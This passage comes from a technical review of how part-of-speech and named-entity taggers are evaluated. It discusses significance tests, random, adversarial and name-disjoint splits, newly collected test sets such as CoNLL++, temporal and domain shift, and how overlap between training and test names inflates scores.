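Most of the ranking holds on random splits. The exception is Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which was significant on the standard split but on only one random split of the Penn Treebank and none of OntoNotes. Gorman and Bedrick describe such a result as "overfit to the standard split" and not a genuine improvement.

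Alternatively, the lead may have been real but the corrected test too weak to detect it. A gap of 0.13 points is only about 170 of the 129,654 test tokens. Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25% raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8√(d/n) to about 3.9√(d/n), where d is again the share of tokens that exactly one of the two taggers gets right. Gorman and Bedrick do not report d, but in their OntoNotes result a gap of 0.05 points on 98,277 tokens gave a p-value of 0.137, which implies that d is about 1.1%. If d is similar on the Penn Treebank, the corrected test can detect a gap of about 0.11 points with 80% power. A steady lead of 0.13 points should then have been significant in about 18 of the 20 splits, or in about 15 if the rounding of the published accuracies is as unfavourable as possible.

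Low power therefore does not explain the result by itself. The table also shows that the test detected LAPOS's lead over Collins in all twenty splits and NLP4J's lead over Stanford in nineteen, although both leads were smaller than 0.13 points on the standard split. So Stanford's lead over LAPOS must have shrunk on the random splits.

It probably did not vanish on the Penn Treebank, though. Stanford did worse than LAPOS in only two of the twenty splits there, and was significantly better in one. A true lead of about 0.04 points would produce roughly those counts, and the corrected test would nearly always miss a lead that small. On OntoNotes, Stanford did worse in 14 of the 20 splits, which is compatible with no difference at all. (The splits share most of their sentences, so they are worth fewer than twenty independent trials.)

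Overfitting could explain why Stanford's lead over LAPOS shrank, but it should tend to shrink the leads of newer taggers generally, and on the Penn Treebank LAPOS's lead over Collins and NLP4J's over Stanford seem to have grown. The random splits may also be a different kind of test. They put sentences from one article into both the training and the test data, which leaves fewer unseen words and, critics say, makes the test too easy. Stanford's advantage over LAPOS was largest on unseen words, at 90.6% to 88.7% on the standard split. This fits its smaller lead over LAPOS, but not NLP4J's larger lead over Stanford, since NLP4J was better still on unseen words. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because changing the split changed both the particular test sentences and their relation to the training text.

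### A verdict of no practical difference

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, compared the same six taggers with a method that, unlike McNemar's test, can show that two taggers are equally good for practical purposes. They randomly divided each corpus into ten parts twenty times, and each time tested on every part in turn. This gave 200 scores per tagger on each corpus.

A Bayesian model uses these scores to estimate how two taggers would compare on a new corpus. Either tagger can be better by more than 0.2 points of accuracy, or the two can count as equivalent because the gap is smaller. Equivalence was the most likely outcome for LAPOS and Stanford in 82% of the samples drawn from the model. Flair beat NLP4J in 80%. The resulting order, from worst to best, is TnT, Collins, LAPOS and Stanford together, NLP4J, and Flair.

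The finding that Stanford and LAPOS are equivalent does not show whether Stanford's original lead came from overfitting. The disputed gap of 0.13 points lies inside the 0.2-point zone, so the two taggers would count as equivalent even if Stanford led by exactly 0.13 points on every corpus. Szymański and Gorman chose the zone to match the confidence intervals of the earlier study. For future work, they recommend basing it on how much human annotators disagree or on how many errors are acceptable in a later task.

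The percentages should also be read with care. The model estimates a 16% chance that TnT would beat Flair on a new corpus, although Flair leads by well over a point on both corpora used. This is probably because the model has only two corpora, with mostly the same text, from which to estimate how much such gaps vary.

### Random splits in NER

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, retrained the NER taggers in three popular software libraries on ten random splits of OntoNotes, which has labels for both names and parts of speech.

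| Library | Lowest F1 | Average F1 | Highest F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 87.98 | 90.77 | 92.19 | 1.17 |
| SparkNLP | 89.60 | 90.04 | 90.41 | 0.20 |
| Stanza | 87.77 | 88.34 | 89.09 | 0.37 |

On a single split, spaCy could have scored more than two points ahead of SparkNLP or well behind it. Over the ten splits, the difference between them was not significant, but both were significantly better than Stanza.

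Vajjala and Balasubramaniam attribute the variation to the splits, but the difficulty of the test sentences cannot explain most of the spread in spaCy's scores, because all three libraries used the same ten splits and SparkNLP's scores hardly changed. spaCy's training was probably less stable, either because of the seed or because it was more sensitive to the choice of training sentences. Telling these causes apart would require training with several seeds on each split.

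### Picking the best of many models

Researchers usually train several models and report the test score of the one that did best on the development data, which should weed out unlucky seeds. Reimers and Gurevych also tested this practice by taking the best of 50 copies from each of their two groups. On English CoNLL-2003, they still found a significant difference between the identical designs in 22% of cases.

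Selection helps so little because the development score is a noisy estimate. Suppose one model has a true F1 of 80 but scores two points too low on the development data, and another has a true F1 of 76 but scores two points too high. Both score 78, so the development data can't show which is better. For English NER, the rank correlation between development and test scores was only 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the copy with the best development score out of 50 should raise the expected test score by only about 0.16 points. In the earlier study, the run of Lample and colleagues' system with the best development score, 94.44, reached 90.31 on the test data, while the second-best, with 94.28, reached 91.00.

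*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) objects to comparing designs by varying the seed alone. Bethard argues that researchers who want the best possible model should tune the seed like any other setting, and that those who want to compare designs in general should vary all the settings. Of 85 papers Bethard reviewed, 24 compared designs by varying only the seed and another 24 used a single fixed seed. The advice to vary all settings is sound, and the comparison of final layers over 232 configurations is a good example of it. Tuning the seed can identify a good model to use, but given the 22% false-positive rate, comparing two tuned models is still a poor way to compare designs.

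Developers of neural taggers also make a selection within each run. Training passes through the data many times, and after each pass, or epoch, the program scores the model on the development data. At the end it keeps the version from the best epoch. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, argued that this habit indirectly wears out test sets:

1. The development data helps to choose the epoch, so it has become part of training and its scores are too optimistic.
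2. Researchers who want a fair comparison between versions of their design therefore turn to the test data.
3. Each of these comparisons adds to adaptive overfitting. If a test set can bear only a fixed number of comparisons, doubling the number per paper halves the number of papers it can serve.

As evidence, van der Goot counted the new models scored on test data in 100 randomly selected papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Half of the 2010 papers tested fewer than four models, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers. The count shows heavier use of test data, but it doesn't show that the choice of epochs caused the increase, because the later papers may have included more experiments.

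The proposed remedy is to set aside a fourth part of the corpus, the tune split, and use it only to choose the epoch. Researchers can then compare versions of a design on the development data and keep the test data for confirming the main result. This leaves less data for training, but for the final run they can add the tune split to the training data and choose the epoch on the development data.

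Van der Goot tried this on two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, with data from nine languages. The best settings found with a tune split differed from those found without one in all nine languages for one parser and in six for the other. None of the differences in final test score was significant. The average score over the nine languages was slightly lower with the tune split for both parsers, so the results do not support the "clear performance improvement" that the paper's conclusion mentions for one of them.

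Equal scores are consistent with the purpose of a tune split, which is to make comparisons on development data trustworthy. The experiment shows that the split does not reduce accuracy much. It did not measure whether the split makes development scores more trustworthy or whether researchers would use test sets less, so the main benefit remains untested.

### What more runs cannot reveal

Retraining with many seeds reveals unstable training, and repeated splits reveal rankings that depend on the choice of sentences. But each kind of repetition reduces only its own part of the uncertainty. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, τ is the standard deviation from sampling test sentences, and a researcher averages S runs on one test set, the standard error is

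√(σ²/S + τ²)

For XLM-R, one of the encoders that Sälevä and colleagues trained on single datasets, σ averaged 1.24 points and τ averaged 1.23. These values give a standard error of 1.75 points for one run and 1.29 for ten, and adding more seeds cannot reduce it below 1.23.

Errors that every run shares do not show up as instability. Gorman and Bedrick calculated the score of an imaginary tagger that is right whenever at least one of their six taggers is right, and it would still get about 1.1% of the tokens wrong. Only reading the sentences can show whether those tokens are hard or wrongly labelled. When they read the sentences on which the six disagreed most, they found many headlines, such as "Foreign Bonds", in which capital letters made ordinary nouns look like names.

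Random splits also keep the mix of sources the same in training and testing. Names that recur in a corpus appear in both, so a tagger that has memorised them scores well every time. SparkNLP's F1 stayed at about 90 across the ten OntoNotes splits, each of which drew its training sentences from all the kinds of text in the corpus. When Vajjala and Balasubramaniam trained the same tagger on news alone, it scored 89.5 on news and 63.1 on telephone conversations.

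## Testing on newly collected text

Newly collected text avoids a problem with splitting a corpus again, which reuses sentences that researchers have relied on for years to choose their designs. It can also come from a kind of source missing from the training data, as the telephone conversations were for SparkNLP. But several things usually change at once, so a lower score can have more than one cause.

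Let A be a tagger's score on the old test set and D its score on the new one. Two more scores help to separate the causes, although nobody can measure them exactly. B is the tagger's average score on unlimited text of the same kind as the old test set, and C is its average on unlimited text of the new kind. Then

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

A − B includes both adaptive overfitting and the sampling error of the old sample. B − C is the effect of the changed text and any change in how annotators labelled it. C − D is the sampling error of the new sample. To isolate adaptive overfitting, researchers have to keep B − C close to zero, which restricts where the new text can come from.

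| Source of the new test set | What differs from the old test set | Possible causes of a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Same publisher, same months | Nobody has chosen designs by it | Adaptive overfitting |
| Same publisher, later years | Also names, topics and wording | Adaptive overfitting or ageing |
| Another kind of source | Also style and subject matter | Any of these, or the change of source |

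The new text may also be harder. Researchers can check this by having people do the task on both sets. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) did this for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. People scored about equally well on all the new test sets, so the text was not harder in itself, but how far the models' scores fell depended strongly on where the text came from. The study found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

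### Harder splits as a substitute

Labelling new text is expensive, so some researchers have looked for splits of an existing corpus that predict how well a tagger will do on new text. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of split on seven language tasks, including part-of-speech tagging on the Wall Street Journal corpus. A random split assigns sentences to the training and test data by chance. A length split puts roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test data, so every test sentence is longer than any training sentence.

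The adversarial split makes the test data as different from the training data as possible. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Finding the worst possible split would take too long, so Søgaard and colleagues approximated it:

1. Represent each sentence as a point and compute the distances between points.
2. Pick one sentence at random as a centre.
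3. Put its nearest neighbours in the test data, and use everything else for training and development.
4. Repeat with new centres and average the scores.

As newly collected text they used English newswire from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which is part of OntoNotes. They reported error reductions instead of accuracies, because the difficulty of guessing varies between samples:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

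Here p_s is the tagger's accuracy and p_b is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 0.962 means the tagger avoids 96.2% of the errors that guessing would make.

| Test data | Error reduction |
|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.961 |
| Random splits | 0.962 |
| Longest sentences | 0.960 |
| Adversarial splits | 0.944 |
| Xinhua newswire | 0.927 |

The error rate is 3.8% on random splits and 7.3% on Xinhua, almost twice as high. The adversarial splits predict about half of that increase, and the length split almost none.

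Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the result for part-of-speech tagging. They checked that the new text was similar to the old. A simple classifier using only frequent words could tell the treebank's development sections from its test sections with 64% accuracy, and from the Xinhua text with 69%. This check does not cover rare words or labelling habits.

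The choice of split also affected which design looked better. The tagger ended in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses the best label sequence for a whole sentence. Removing the CRF lowered the error reduction on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on Xinhua from 0.927 to 0.930, a difference that Søgaard and colleagues call significant. This does not contradict Reimers and Gurevych's strong evidence for CRF layers, which came from test data in the same corpora as the training data. The reversal is small, though, and rests on one new sample. Annotators' habits could also matter, because a CRF learns which labels tend to follow which, and different habits would produce different label sequences.

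On all seven tasks, random splits gave better scores than new text did. Adversarial splits came closer to the new-text scores on average, but they overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on three, so they are a rough guide to performance on new text and not a lower bound.

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (Liu and Dorr, 2024) is more favourable to random splits. Liu and Dorr trained four models to divide words into meaningful parts (such as "avocado" and "s") in 19 languages. When the "new" test data was a random part of the same corpus, set aside beforehand, the models' ranking on it matched their ranking on the evaluation data in 91.47% of cases with random splits and 90.26% with adversarial ones. Random splits also predicted scores on this data well, as they should when it comes from the same corpus. When Liu and Dorr set aside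 deliberately dissimilar data instead, random splits overestimated F1 by 0.15 on average and adversarial splits by 0.09, though random splits still preserved the ranking slightly more often (78.67% of cases against 75.79%).

Adversarial splitting is now easy to do, but different methods can give very different results. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) releases a library with 31 ways of splitting a corpus and tests several of them on 8,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, using a simple classifier on top of a fixed encoder. The classifier's F1 on random splits was 72.1. Testing on the sentences farthest from the average of the corpus lowered this by 14.1 points, and holding out whole clusters of similar sentences lowered it by 11.6. A split designed to minimise similarity between the two parts lowered it by only 1.0, and another that maximised a standard measure of their difference raised it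 by 0.2.

A test set can be very different from the training data without being harder. On a set of film reviews, one of the library's splits separated short sentences from long ones so cleanly that a program could nearly always identify which part a sentence came from. The reviews classifier was equally accurate on both lengths, and its score did not fall. Larson and Shah warn that having so many splits to choose from makes it easy to pick one that makes a model look bad. They advise also reporting the random-split score, the splitting method, its settings and the seeds. Their experiments include no newly collected text, so the results cannot show which split best predicts performance on it.

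### A CoNLL test set from 2020

Liu and Ritter collected a new NER test set, CoNLL++, and tried to make it differ from the CoNLL-2003 test set only in date. Nearly all the articles in the original are Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996, so they took Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 2020. They split the text into tokens with the same program and drew articles at random until they had 46,587 tokens, compared with 46,435 in the original.

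Articles from the old test set were mixed into the annotation work to keep the new labels consistent with the old ones. The new labels for those articles agreed with the originals with an F1 of 95.46. The two annotators agreed with each other with an F1 of 96.23.

The new set has fewer names than the old one (4,007 compared with 5,648), mainly because 71 of the 231 old articles are lists of sports results or similar tables. Removing the tables did not affect the results.

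Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 taggers on the original 1996 training data, most of them with five seeds, and scored them on both test sets. The taggers date from 2005 to 2020. The last column gives the change as a percentage of the old F1.

| Tagger | Latest pretraining text | F1, 1996 text | F1, 2020 text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Lample and colleagues' design | 2014 | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.3% |
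| LSTM, Ma and Hovy's design | 2014 | 90.25 | 84.37 | −6.5% |
| Flair | 2014 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.6% |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.0% |
| T5 (large) | 2019 | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.6% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.6% |
| LUKE | 2019 | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.1% |

When Reimers and Gurevych retrained the two designs in the first two rows, the median scores differed by only 0.17 points. On the 2020 text, the designs are almost 12 points apart. Some of that gap may come from the code, because Liu and Ritter used other people's reimplementations.

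The age of the text may have an effect even when the change in F1 is near zero, because the new test set may be easier in other ways. Correcting the CoNLL-2003 labels raised one tagger's F1 by three points, so if the 2020 labels are cleaner than the old ones, they could offset a real loss of a point or two.

None of the taggers was pretrained on text from December 2020. Recent language models may well have been trained on those articles, so anyone repeating the experiment today would need newer articles.

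### Two checks for adaptive overfitting

Liu and Ritter first checked for adaptive overfitting with a method from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a study of image recognition. The method plots each model's score on the new test set against its score on the old one and fits a straight line. If later models had improved partly by fitting quirks of the old test set, each point gained on that set should bring less than a point on the new one, so the slope would be below 1. The slope for the NER taggers was 2.73. Liu and Ritter concluded that two decades of development had caused no adaptive overfitting.

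That conclusion is too strong, because the taggers with higher old scores also tended to have newer and larger pretraining corpora. Let x be a tagger's old score, o the part of it that comes from test-set reuse, and d the number of points the tagger loses because the text has changed. Its new score is y = x − o − d, apart from sampling error. The slope of the line is then

slope = 1 − cov(o, x)/var(x) − cov(d, x)/var(x)

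where var is the variance across taggers and cov the covariance. Test-set reuse lowers the slope if o grows with x. But if better taggers lose less on new text, cov(d, x) is negative and the last term raises the slope. Suppose that a later tagger gains two points on the old test set, one of them spurious, and that newer pretraining cuts its loss on the 2020 text by three points. Its new score rises by four points. The slope is 2, even though half of the old gain was worthless.

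Comparing different sizes of the same model removes this confusion, because they share a pretraining corpus. The published scores give a slope of about 1.8 for the four sizes of T5 and 1.6 for the four sizes of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. (RoBERTa points the other way. Its larger version gained 0.63 points on the old text and 0.17 on the new, but two sizes are too few to fit a meaningful line.)

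So the pretraining data probably accounts for part of the slope of 2.73, but not all of the excess over 1. Harder new text would also tend to produce a slope above 1. If a better tagger removes half of the errors on both sets, and the new set had twice as many errors, the new score rises twice as much. The right comparison is with the slope that would occur without overfitting, which may be well above 1.

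The slope makes it unlikely that most of the progress since 2005 was spurious. Recht and colleagues, who also found slopes above 1, claimed only to have ruled out "the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting". They wrote that detecting other forms would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution. Even a carefully collected set can fail to match the original distribution. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) found a significant gap on a closely matched new set of images and attributed it to a small change in the data.

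For their second check, Liu and Ritter pooled the CoNLL-2003 articles and split them again into sets of the original sizes. On the new test set, 15 of 17 taggers scored higher than on the original, by 0.4 to 3.0%. Adaptive overfitting to the original test set should have made scores fall.

They made only one such split, to save computing time, and note that it may have been an easy one. Any random resplit can also be expected to raise scores, because it removes the gap of about three months between the training and test articles. A general rise of 1 or 2% could therefore hide a smaller loss from overfitting.

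Differences between taggers are more informative than the general rise. The three LSTM taggers from 2016 gained 2.4% on average, and the other 14 gained 1.4%. Adaptive overfitting would produce a gap in this direction if the old test set had more influence on newer designs. But the older taggers may instead have benefited more from seeing the same names in training, and one split isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The Reuters corpus runs from August 1996 to August 1997, so researchers could build a better test by labelling more articles from December 1996 under the original rules.

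### The age of the pretraining text

Liu and Ritter attribute most of the losses to temporal drift, meaning the time between a tagger's pretraining text and the test text. In their most direct experiment, they pretrained two older systems, Flair and ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of the original text, which was mostly news from 2007 to 2011. They kept the rest of the procedure the same.

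| System | Pretraining news | F1, 1996 text | F1, 2020 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2007–2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 |
| ELMo | 2016–2019 | 92.11 | 90.79 |
| Flair | 2007–2011 | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| Flair | 2016–2019 | 90.91 | 88.46 |

ELMo's results are good evidence of drift, because training on newer text raised its score on the 2020 articles by 3.7 points and barely lowered its score on the 1996 articles. Flair's results are weaker evidence, because more than half of the 2.7-point reduction in the gap between its two scores came from a lower score on the 1996 articles.

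They also pretrained a RoBERTa model further on news from a single year, once for each year from 2007 to 2019. The correlation between the year and the change in F1 was 0.55, which is just short of significance at the 5% level with 13 years, and it drops to about 0.3 without 2019. The effect is small in any case, since scores on the 2020 text ranged from 92.7 to 93.3, and the same model without the extra pretraining scored 93.1. The model had already been trained on text from as late as 2019, so adding older news may not have made it much more out of date.

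Pretraining date cannot explain all the results. The two LSTM designs in the earlier table used word vectors from the same period, yet one lost three times as much as the other. Model size also mattered within the BERT, ALBERT and T5 families. The amount of labelled training data mattered too. Flair lost 9.0% on the 2020 text when trained on 10% of the data and 5.6% when trained on all of it, although RoBERTa lost nothing even with 10%.

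### Large gaps and small leads

The finding that progress on CoNLL-2003 mostly carried over to 2020 is compatible with Gorman and Bedrick's finding that a published lead can disappear on random splits, because the two results concern score gaps of different sizes. The slope describes a trend across taggers whose old scores span about seven F1 points, whereas Stanford's doubtful lead over LAPOS was 0.13 points of accuracy. If each new record included half a point of luck or test-set fitting, the long-term trend would still be mostly real, but many leads of a few tenths of a point would not be.

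Liu and Ritter's own data contains both patterns. Their table of detailed scores lists 19 taggers, 12 of which score between 91.0 and 92.8 on the old test set. On the 2020 text, the same 12 range from 72.6 to 93.3. T5's large version climbed 11 places in the ranking, and Stanza, a software library, fell eight. Liu and Dorr saw something similar in their word-division task. The best model led by about 0.12 F1 on average and kept its place in every language, while two models that were often less than 0.02 apart changed places from one language to another. (They counted the two orders as the same when they calculated their percentages.)

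### From company filings to tweets

Changing the source of the text can reduce a tagger's performance far more than a 24-year gap between training and test text. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained taggers on 1,014 sentences from financial agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then tested the taggers on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and Twitter. One tagger was a fine-tuned BERT, and the others were small language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that write out a list of names.

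| Tagger | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.2 | 52.1 | 47.7 |

The filings test set has only 295 names, so BERT's score of 70.3 has a margin of error of about five points either way. The 32-point drop is much larger than that, so even a small test set can reveal a failure of this size. The larger Qwen model's score did not drop, but Zheng and colleagues trained it with only one seed. They also ignored a name's position in the sentence when scoring the language models, so comparisons with BERT are approximate.

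Zheng and colleagues point out that the three test sets differ in topic, period, annotation and density of names as well as in style. The mix of names also differs, with people accounting for 68% of the names in the filings and 24% in the news, where organisations are the largest group. The tweets are about general topics, not finance, and the researchers kept only those whose names all fitted their three types, which excluded 2,179 of 2,807. Keeping all the tweets and ignoring the extra types lowered BERT's F1 further, to 19.5. The drop is real, but the experiment cannot show how much of it any one difference caused.

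A user might accept the names a tagger is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works only if confidence scores still separate correct names from wrong ones on new text. Zheng and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct name has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. For the smaller Qwen model, they compared several confidence scores, including the average probability of the whole output, the probability of the words in each name, and the share of five repeated outputs that contain the name.

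| Confidence score | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, words of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, repeated outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The two confidence scores that worked best on filings were the worst on tweets, so choosing a score by its results on familiar text would have meant choosing the wrong one for tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the whole-output score failed because of the output format. Most of what the model writes is brackets and field names, which it predicts with near certainty on any text, and this hides its uncertainty about the names.

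Rejecting low-confidence sentences helped on filings and news but not on tweets. On filings, 34.3% of the smaller Qwen model's outputs contained an error, but among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% did. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15 and 25% when the model answered only a small share of sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence score was useful for finding the correct ones. Generating the output five times did not help either, because the model marked the same prominent capitalised words as people or organisations each time. Zheng and colleagues recommend screening out very unfamiliar text before relying on confidence scores, but they did not build or test such a screen.

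## Separating names and words the tagger has seen from those it has not

Memorisation is easier to isolate than the effects of new text. An existing test set contains some names that occur in the training data and some that do not, so researchers can compare a tagger's results on the two groups without new annotation.

The proportion of seen to unseen names varies between corpora. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais (2020), in *HardEval*, found that 2,600 of the 5,648 names in the CoNLL-2003 test set, or 46%, never occur as names in the training data. The other 54%, which do, are called the entity overlap. In the development data only 32% of the names are new, presumably because those stories date from the same period as the training stories. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) reports that 72% of the names are new in the test set of MUC-7, an older news corpus. A tagger that relies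 on memory would therefore score much better on some test sets than on others.

### Recall on clean names

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, used this comparison to measure how much overlap inflates F1. They treat an entity as a pair of its exact words and its type. They call a test entity contaminated if the same pair occurs in the training data, and clean otherwise. "Washington" as a place is therefore clean if the training data has it only as a person. Matching is case-sensitive, so "GERMANY" in a headline is clean if the training data has only "Germany".

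Recall on clean entities is simple to compute:

R(clean) = clean entities found / clean entities in the test set

Precision is harder, because a wrongly marked name is not a true entity and so belongs to neither group. Babl and colleagues use the ordinary precision on the whole test set, P(orig):

F1(clean) = 2 × P(orig) × R(clean) / (P(orig) + R(clean))

∆F1 = F1(orig) − F1(clean)

Their example is the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie". A tagger looking for people marks Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice and Bob are correct, and only Alice occurs in the training data. There are three ways to count precision:

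- Scoring the output against the clean names alone gives 1/3, because Alice now counts as a mistake. This is plainly unfair to the tagger.
- Removing Alice from the output first leaves Bob and Charlie, so precision is 1/2.
- Precision on the whole sentence is 2/3.

Babl and colleagues chose the last of these because it is easy to compute. It requires only the usual precision and a second scoring run for R(clean), with no need to filter the tagger's output.

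The choice makes ∆F1 smaller. In the example, recall is 1 on all names and 1 on clean names, so F1(orig) and F1(clean) are both 0.8 and ∆F1 is zero. With a precision of 1/2, F1(clean) would be 0.67 and ∆F1 would be 0.13. The same happens in general. If a tagger correctly marks c clean names and s seen names, and makes w false marks, the two precisions are

P(orig) = (c + s) / (c + s + w)

P(filtered) = c / (c + w)

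Removing s from the top and bottom lowers the fraction whenever s and w are above zero. Using P(orig) therefore makes F1(clean) higher and the gap look smaller.

The difference can be large. On ACE05, a corpus of news and other general text, the encoder-based tagger ITER had a recall of 89.66% on all names and 76.91% on clean ones. These figures imply that at most 45% of the names were clean, which would be the share if ITER found every seen name. With the filtered precision, ∆F1 would then be at least 12.8 points, compared with the reported 6.84.

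But the filtered version is also biased, because it counts every false mark against the clean names. In the example, the tagger found the new name just as reliably as the old one, so a ∆F1 of zero seems the better answer. If ITER had found clean names as often as it found names overall, the filtered precision would still have produced a ∆F1 of about 5.5 points on ACE05. Comparing recall directly avoids the problem. Tu and Lignos had already done this in 2021 with their "tough mentions" recall, which covers names that are new to the tagger and names that can have more than one type.

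### How much overlap adds to the score

Babl and colleagues trained three taggers with different architectures on the original training data of five datasets. Besides ITER, these were ASP, which generates its output step by step, and DiffusionNER, which starts from random name boundaries and refines them. The last column below gives the range of ∆F1 over the taggers. (ASP failed to train on GENIA.)

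| Dataset | Test sentences with a seen name | ITER recall, all names | ITER recall, clean names | ∆F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05, general text | 70% | 89.66 | 76.91 | 6.34 to 8.85 |
| CoNLL04, news | 83% | 91.41 | 87.43 | 2.02 to 3.19 |
| GENIA, molecular biology | 74% | 79.95 | 73.07 | 3.19 to 3.67 |
| NYT, news | 99% | 94.53 | 72.65 | 7.68 to 14.91 |
| SciERC, scientific text | 50% | 71.25 | 67.39 | 1.62 to 1.88 |

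On NYT, ITER misses about 5% of all names but 27% of the new ones. Anyone planning to use it on articles about unfamiliar people would want to know the second figure.

It is tempting to conclude that taggers memorise a lot on NYT and very little on SciERC. The table does not support that, because ∆F1 compares clean names with all names, not with seen names. If q is the share of test names that are seen, then

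R(orig) − R(clean) = q × (R(seen) − R(clean))

A dataset with few seen names will have a small difference even if the tagger is far better on them. The recall figures imply that at least 82% of the names in the NYT test set are seen. Babl and colleagues do not print the exact shares. If the share q were 90% on NYT and 20% on SciERC, ITER's recall would be higher on seen names than on clean ones by about 24 points on NYT and about 19 on SciERC. ∆F1 measures how much the overlap inflates a published score. To measure how much a tagger depends on familiar names, it is better to report R(seen) and R(clean) side by side, with the number of names in each group.

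The same point affects their largest experiment, which deliberately varied the overlap. For each dataset, they built training sets of equal size in which from 0 to 100% of the sentences shared a name with the test set, in steps of ten points. They drew five random training sets at each of the eleven levels, or 55 per dataset, and kept the test set fixed. With three architectures and five datasets, this makes 825 models, counting ASP's failed runs on GENIA.

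The correlation between the contamination level and ∆F1 was 0.57. Much of this follows from how ∆F1 is defined, since adding sentences that share names with the test set raises q. At 0% contamination, no test name is seen, so ∆F1 must be zero. The correlation between the contamination level and F1 on clean names is more informative. It was slightly positive (0.18), so there is no sign that seeing some test names in training made the taggers worse at finding the others. However, the more contaminated training sets also had more labelled examples, because sentences that share names with the test set tend to contain more names. The experiment supports the claim that overlap inflates F1, but not the claim that it stops taggers from learning to generalise.

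### Splitting a corpus so that names do not cross

Overlap can also be removed when the corpus is divided. Some datasets are designed this way from the start. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) describes WNUT17, a collection of tweets and comments, as having no exact overlap between training and test names. For existing corpora, Babl and colleagues propose a method based on a minimum cut:

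1. Represent each document (in some datasets, each sentence) as a point in a network.
2. Link two documents if they share any entities, and give the link a weight equal to the number they share.
3. Divide the network into training, development and test parts of roughly the required sizes, so that the total weight of the links between parts is as small as possible.

An existing program, METIS, does the last step. The method eliminated the overlap on ACE05, SciERC, GENIA and ADE (a corpus about drug side effects), and reduced it on CoNLL-2003 and NYT.

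The algorithm ignores entity types, so it can divide them unevenly. On ACE05 and GENIA, it left some types with fewer than 20 examples in the training, development or test set. Changing the proportions to 80% training, 10% development and 10% test fixed this, but users have to check the counts for each type. Scores on the new split also cannot be compared with scores on the standard split.

Keeping each name on only one side of the split also makes the test set unusual. All the sentences that mention a common name such as "China" must go into the same part, along with any sentences that share other names with them, and so on. The resulting group will often be so large that it fits only in the training data, which leaves the test data with rarer names and sentences that contain no names. Documents on one subject also tend to stay together, so the test data may differ in topic. Like the adversarial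 splits discussed earlier, a minimum-cut split makes the test harder in several ways at once. Babl and colleagues report no tagger scores on their new splits, so their results do not show how much harder. It is usually simpler to keep the standard split and report recall on its clean names, and they have published the lists needed to do that.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar labels

A name can be new even though all its words are familiar. The OntoNotes test set has 3,597 new names but only 3,494 new words, including words outside names. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais therefore divided the test set by word instead of by name, into three groups:

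- unseen words, which do not occur in the training data
- words with a label shift, which do occur there but usually with a different label
- all other words, which a tagger can get right by remembering their usual label

Their example is a sentence about a planned alliance between British Airways and American Airlines, which the government might refer to the "Monopolies and Mergers Commission". "Monopolies" and "Mergers" are unseen. "And" has a label shift because it is hardly ever part of a name in the training data. "British" in "British Airways" also has a label shift because it is part of an organisation's name here but is usually labelled as a nationality (a kind of miscellaneous name in CoNLL-2003).

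Four NER systems of the time each mislabelled about 2 to 3% of all tokens in the CoNLL-2003 test set. Their error rates were 6 to 9% on unseen words and 27 to 40% on words with a label shift. BERT was the best system on both groups, which together contain 14.5% of the test tokens but accounted for 74% of its errors. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) found the same order of difficulty for whole names. Names with a different type in the CoNLL-2003 training data were harder than names that did not occur there.

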